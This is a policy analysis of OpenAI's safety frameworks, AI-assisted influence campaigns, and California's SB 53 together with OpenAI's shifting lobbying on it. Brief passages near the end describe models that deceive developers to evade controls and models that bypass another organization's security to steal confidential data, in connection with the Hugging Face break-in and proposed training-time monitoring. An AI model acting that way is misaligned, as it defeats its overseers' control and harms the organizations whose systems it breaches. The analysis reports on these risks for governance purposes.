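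Some of the Russian fakes had visible effects. In May, during protests in Bolivia, the operators released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that the government had to deny it. OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few rise above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, its first high-impact ratings. Only four months earlier, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) had examined a campaign of Chinese origin against American data centers and found no meaningful reach beyond the campaign's own accounts.

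These findings give OpenAI's approach some support. Its investigators learned who the operators were targeting, how they managed their staff and how they got their material published, none of which a laboratory test would have shown. The campaigns also relied heavily on people. Much of what the research center published was original work by its employees, and OpenAI said both campaigns closely resembled those of "the pre-AI age". OpenAI could hardly have predicted either campaign from a high score on a persuasion test.

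However, investigations come late. The first of the Iranian articles appeared in July 2025, about fifteen months before OpenAI announced the bans. Investigators also see only what happens on OpenAI's services and what they can trace from there. Even a high impact rating mostly reflects attention, such as fact-checks and official denials. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, notes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether these campaigns change public opinion.

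Tests before release would show whether a new model is so persuasive that an influence campaign no longer needs a front organization or invented journalists, and would give OpenAI time to prepare. The disclosure clause in the beta's successor covers only Tracked Categories, so when OpenAI removed persuasion, it also removed any duty to publish how persuasive its models are.

### The return of the subject as "harmful manipulation"

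In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were unhappy that the latest draft of the EU Code of Practice had made it voluntary to test models for the risk of spreading disinformation and undermining democracy. The final code, published that July, requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation as one of four risks, along with cyber offense, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

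OpenAI therefore covers the same four in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. The document defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. The election campaign in the example above easily fits this definition. The document's general bar for severe harm is also much lower than version 2's, since a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage counts as severe.

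However, OpenAI treats manipulation differently from the other three risks. It estimates the probability and severity of those three and divides each into three tiers of model capability. It sets no tiers for manipulation and writes that its approach "remains exploratory" because the field is so new. It adds that monitoring after release may work better than evaluating models beforehand, which is essentially the position it took in April 2025.

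Novelty is a weak excuse for not defining tiers for manipulation, since OpenAI had published four risk levels for persuasion and a list of sample tests in December 2023. It also wrote tiers for loss of control, even though it calls most of them exploratory. The EU code calls for signatories to define measurable tiers, based on what a model can do, for each of the four risks, and OpenAI's entry on manipulation does not appear to do this. The published document only summarizes the safety framework that OpenAI maintains under the code, so the full version may contain more.

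## The letter to California and the law that followed

On 11 August 2025, a week after announcing that it would sign the EU Code of Practice, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to try to make the code count in California as well. The state legislature was considering SB 53, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that drew on the recommendations of an expert group. Newsom had set up the group after vetoing Wiener's more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

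### What OpenAI asked for

In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed a parallel framework such as the EU code or entered a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency. He did not name SB 53, but the request would have covered it. OpenAI was already working with CAISI and about to sign the EU code, so it would have qualified on both counts before the law took effect.

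Lehane mainly argued against duplication, writing that the EU code already created requirements similar to many that California was considering. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

He also argued that national bodies can carry out testing "that a state simply cannot do", because such testing requires security expertise and access to sensitive information. This is true, but SB 53 did not ask the state to test models. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2030 to check whether they followed their own safety protocols, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*.

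Lehane asked for small firms to be exempt from rules that larger companies could more easily bear. He warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the California Environmental Quality Act, which OpenAI blamed in its post for making housing much harder to build. But SB 53 already applied its main duties only to developers with more than $100 million in revenue.

Finally, he wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if inconsistent rules burdened their American competitors. But Chinese companies can also decline to sign the EU code or an agreement with CAISI, so this argument is no reason to prefer either to a state law.

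In its post, OpenAI mentions "previous submissions to Gov. Newsom" without identifying them. Some of the arguments were at least a year old, since OpenAI had also said in its 2024 letter against SB 1047 that federal rules would help the United States compete with China.

### What each regime makes a developer disclose

The proposal treats three very different arrangements as interchangeable. The table compares them, using SB 53 as it became law.

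| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | CAISI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the public | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Nothing |
| To the authorities | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | The framework, model reports and serious incidents | Access to models for the agreed tests |
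| To nobody | Full test results and redacted passages | Little that bears on the main risks, though the public may not see it | Anything outside the agreed tests |
| If the developer breaks its word | The state can seek a fine | The code is voluntary, but the EU AI Act behind it is binding | The developer can withdraw |

The EU code's documentation requirements are fairly close to SB 53's. Regulators may learn more under the code, but the public learns less. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported in September 2025 that signatories must produce safety frameworks and model cards but don't have to publish them in full.

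Under Lehane's proposal, a CAISI agreement would have been enough by itself, though it is a much weaker substitute. It provides for tests of particular models, mostly for national security risks, and does not protect employees who report violations.

In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds distinguishes harmonization from substitution. Harmonization aligns definitions and cuts duplicate paperwork, but each authority can still enforce its own rules. With substitution, a company that satisfies one authority automatically satisfies the other. Lehane asked for substitution, though he spoke of harmonization. His wording also made the exemption depend on signing the code, so a developer that signed it and then broke it might still have counted as compliant in California.

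Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, doubted that the company wanted a strong national standard. Transformer reported that he called its position "very disingenuous" because OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected that the company just wanted fewer bills.

There is still a good case for a single federal standard. A developer that files different documents on the same risks in fifty states may spend time on paperwork instead of safety, and only the federal government can test models against classified information. Even Anthropic, a rival developer that supported SB 53, wrote to legislators that frontier safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level", but that AI would keep advancing without agreement in Washington.

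OpenAI's argument is weak on that last point because there was no federal law for California to defer to. California could have reduced duplication by accepting the documents that developers write for the EU, on condition that they also publish them, but Lehane did not propose that condition.

### What SB 53 became

The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. The committee attributes the changes to opponents' concerns in general and doesn't mention OpenAI's letter.

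Three business groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, still wanted amendments. They objected that a paperwork error could cost $1 million and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They also opposed the bill's focus on large companies, arguing that small ones could build dangerous models too. OpenAI, by contrast, had wanted small developers exempted. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

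The final text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains, or begins to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful supervision, or a model that evades control.

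A large developer has to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and the dangers of using models internally. The developer can choose high thresholds or weak safeguards as long as it describes them. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change.

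The developer must also publish a report on or before the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card is enough if it contains this information.

These rules fill several gaps in the Preparedness Framework's disclosure clause, which sets no deadline and does not require OpenAI to mark what it leaves out. Under SB 53, a developer may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. However, OpenAI commits to more detail in the framework than the law requires, because it promises to disclose the capability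 evaluations themselves and not just summaries.

Other information goes to the state in confidence. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If they discover that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. The public can't request these reports, but the office must publish anonymized annual summaries of incidents, starting in 2027.

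The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Large developers may not mislead the public about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. A lawsuit would probably hurt a company of OpenAI's size more through publicity than through the fine.

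### Substitutes, and a model like GPT-4.1

OpenAI got very little of the exemption it had requested. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then follow those rules instead, but if it breaks them, it also violates state law. This option covers only incident reporting, so the developer still has to publish its framework and release reports. The office can't designate an agreement with CAISI, because it isn't a law, regulation or guidance document, and California's law has no equivalent option for the EU code.

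OpenAI nevertheless welcomed the law for creating "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*.

SB 53 became law too late to cover GPT-4.1. Whether it would cover a similar model today depends on how much computing power went into the model, so OpenAI could no longer exempt one by calling it "not a frontier model". OpenAI has not disclosed that figure for GPT-4.1. The law counts the computing power used for the original training run and any later modifications, but it does not specify whether the total for a small model trained to imitate a larger one includes the computing power used for the larger one.

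If such a model were above the threshold, OpenAI would have to publish a report by the day of release. The report might still contain little about danger, because the law requires summaries of whatever assessments the developer's own framework required. The framework also describes how the company decides whether an update to a model is substantial enough to need a report.

### One document for two regimes

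SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. It is unclear which document served as its framework under the law between those dates. OpenAI (2026) mentions no earlier one in its announcement. In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, both OpenAI and its critics based their arguments on the wording of the Preparedness Framework, which suggests but does not prove that it was the relevant document. The system card for that model could have served as the release report.

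In California, the new document is the one the law requires, which OpenAI calls "our Frontier AI Framework". In Europe, the same document is the public summary of a fuller framework. One text can therefore serve both regimes, which weakens the complaint that state rules mean duplicate work.

OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go beyond legal requirements. The two documents differ most in their commitments on safeguards.

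| Subject | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model at the highest capability level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | No deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| A model one level below, in cybersecurity | Security controls and safeguards against misuse, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | "Appropriate" safeguards, with none assigned to a particular level |
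| Outside experts | Testing if it is available and feasible and OpenAI thinks the deployment warrants it | OpenAI "may solicit" their input |
| Changes | The company publishes a list of changes | The company publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days |

SB 53 penalizes a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If that framework is only the document OpenAI has named, California can't fine the company for breaking the promises in the middle column, including the promise to halt development. The critics' complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex would also be hard to bring as a legal claim, because the Frontier Governance Framework does not contain the sentence about misalignment safeguards that they relied on. This is an inference from the texts, as the law does not explain what happens when a developer has two frameworks.

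The Preparedness Framework may still have some legal force. The law defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that definition. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details of how the company governs deployment. A court could therefore decide that both count as frontier AI frameworks under the law.

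The second reason is the ban on misleading statements, which applies to any public claim about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk. If the company said it had followed the Preparedness Framework when it had not, the attorney general could sue over the statement even if the promise to follow the framework was unenforceable.

SB 53 has therefore strengthened OpenAI's duties to publish, but it also gives developers a reason to keep the enforceable document vague. A company can be fined for failing to provide a specific safeguard it promised, and it is much harder to prove that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate" safeguards.

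### From exemption to stricter rules

By June 2026, OpenAI supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois in its policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026), but it wanted Congress to override state rules on the same risks once it had passed a comprehensive federal framework. The day it released the agenda, OpenAI also published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), the federal plan that Brundage had found missing.

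In a July post, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) called this strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that together become a national standard for Congress to adopt. He listed independent audits, which California had dropped from SB 53 a year earlier, among the core elements of such laws, and warned states against "policy creep".

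Five weeks later, on 21 August, OpenAI asked California to expand its AI law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

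The request followed the Hugging Face break-in, which had not triggered SB 53's reporting rules. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that steals another company's data can fall outside all four. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of the bill, thought it was helpful for OpenAI to say that models can be dangerous before release, because the idea was still new to policymakers.

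Lehane went further on 9 September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, and endorsed four California bills that were awaiting Newsom's decision:

- SB 813, to designate independent organizations that can assess AI risks
- AB 1405, to set standards for AI auditors
- SB 1119, to protect children and teenagers who use companion chatbots
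- AB 1864, to make companies that synthesize genes follow federal screening standards.

He acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. He still preferred federal rules on technical assessment, as he had in 2025. But he now wanted states to act until Congress did, whereas the earlier letter proposed letting developers meet California's requirements through a voluntary agreement.

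### Did OpenAI support SB 53?

Lehane's September post also says that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. That is accurate for 2026 but misleading about the period when legislators were considering the bill. The Next Web reports that the company began supporting it only after Newsom signed it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) says in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI lobbied against the bill, and GovTech named the company among the "largest and most vocal opponents".

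OpenAI disputes this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said in October 2025 that the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The committee's September analysis is some evidence for his claim. It lists dozens of supporters, including Anthropic, and nine opponents or critics, but not OpenAI. However, companies can lobby in private or through trade associations, and Transformer reported that the industry was making most of its complaints in Wiener's office.

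The letter is better evidence than either side's description of it. OpenAI asked for an exemption that would have left SB 53 with little or no effect on the company, though it did not ask Newsom to veto the bill. Calling this request a comment on harmonization understates it. Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's dealings over the bill, found the company's later claim of support "a little funny".

### Whom stricter rules would help

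The August request raised the suspicion that OpenAI wanted rules its competitors could not afford. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff, technology and internal reviews could form a "moat" around established companies, but added that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In 2025 it had argued for fewer state rules out of concern that they would burden small firms.

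How much the rules would protect established companies from competition depends on whom they cover. If California applied them only to large frontier developers, companies with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt, and the cost would fall on OpenAI's biggest rivals, which can afford it. OpenAI's proposed federal rules would likewise cover only the few well-resourced laboratories with the most capable systems.

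OpenAI would benefit even from rules limited to its largest rivals. It had already paid for much of the monitoring and had slowed its own training, so a legal duty would place similar burdens on competitors that had not. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that trailing developers would ever slow down voluntarily. If that is right, the rule would protect OpenAI's position but also improve safety in a way that voluntary policies cannot.
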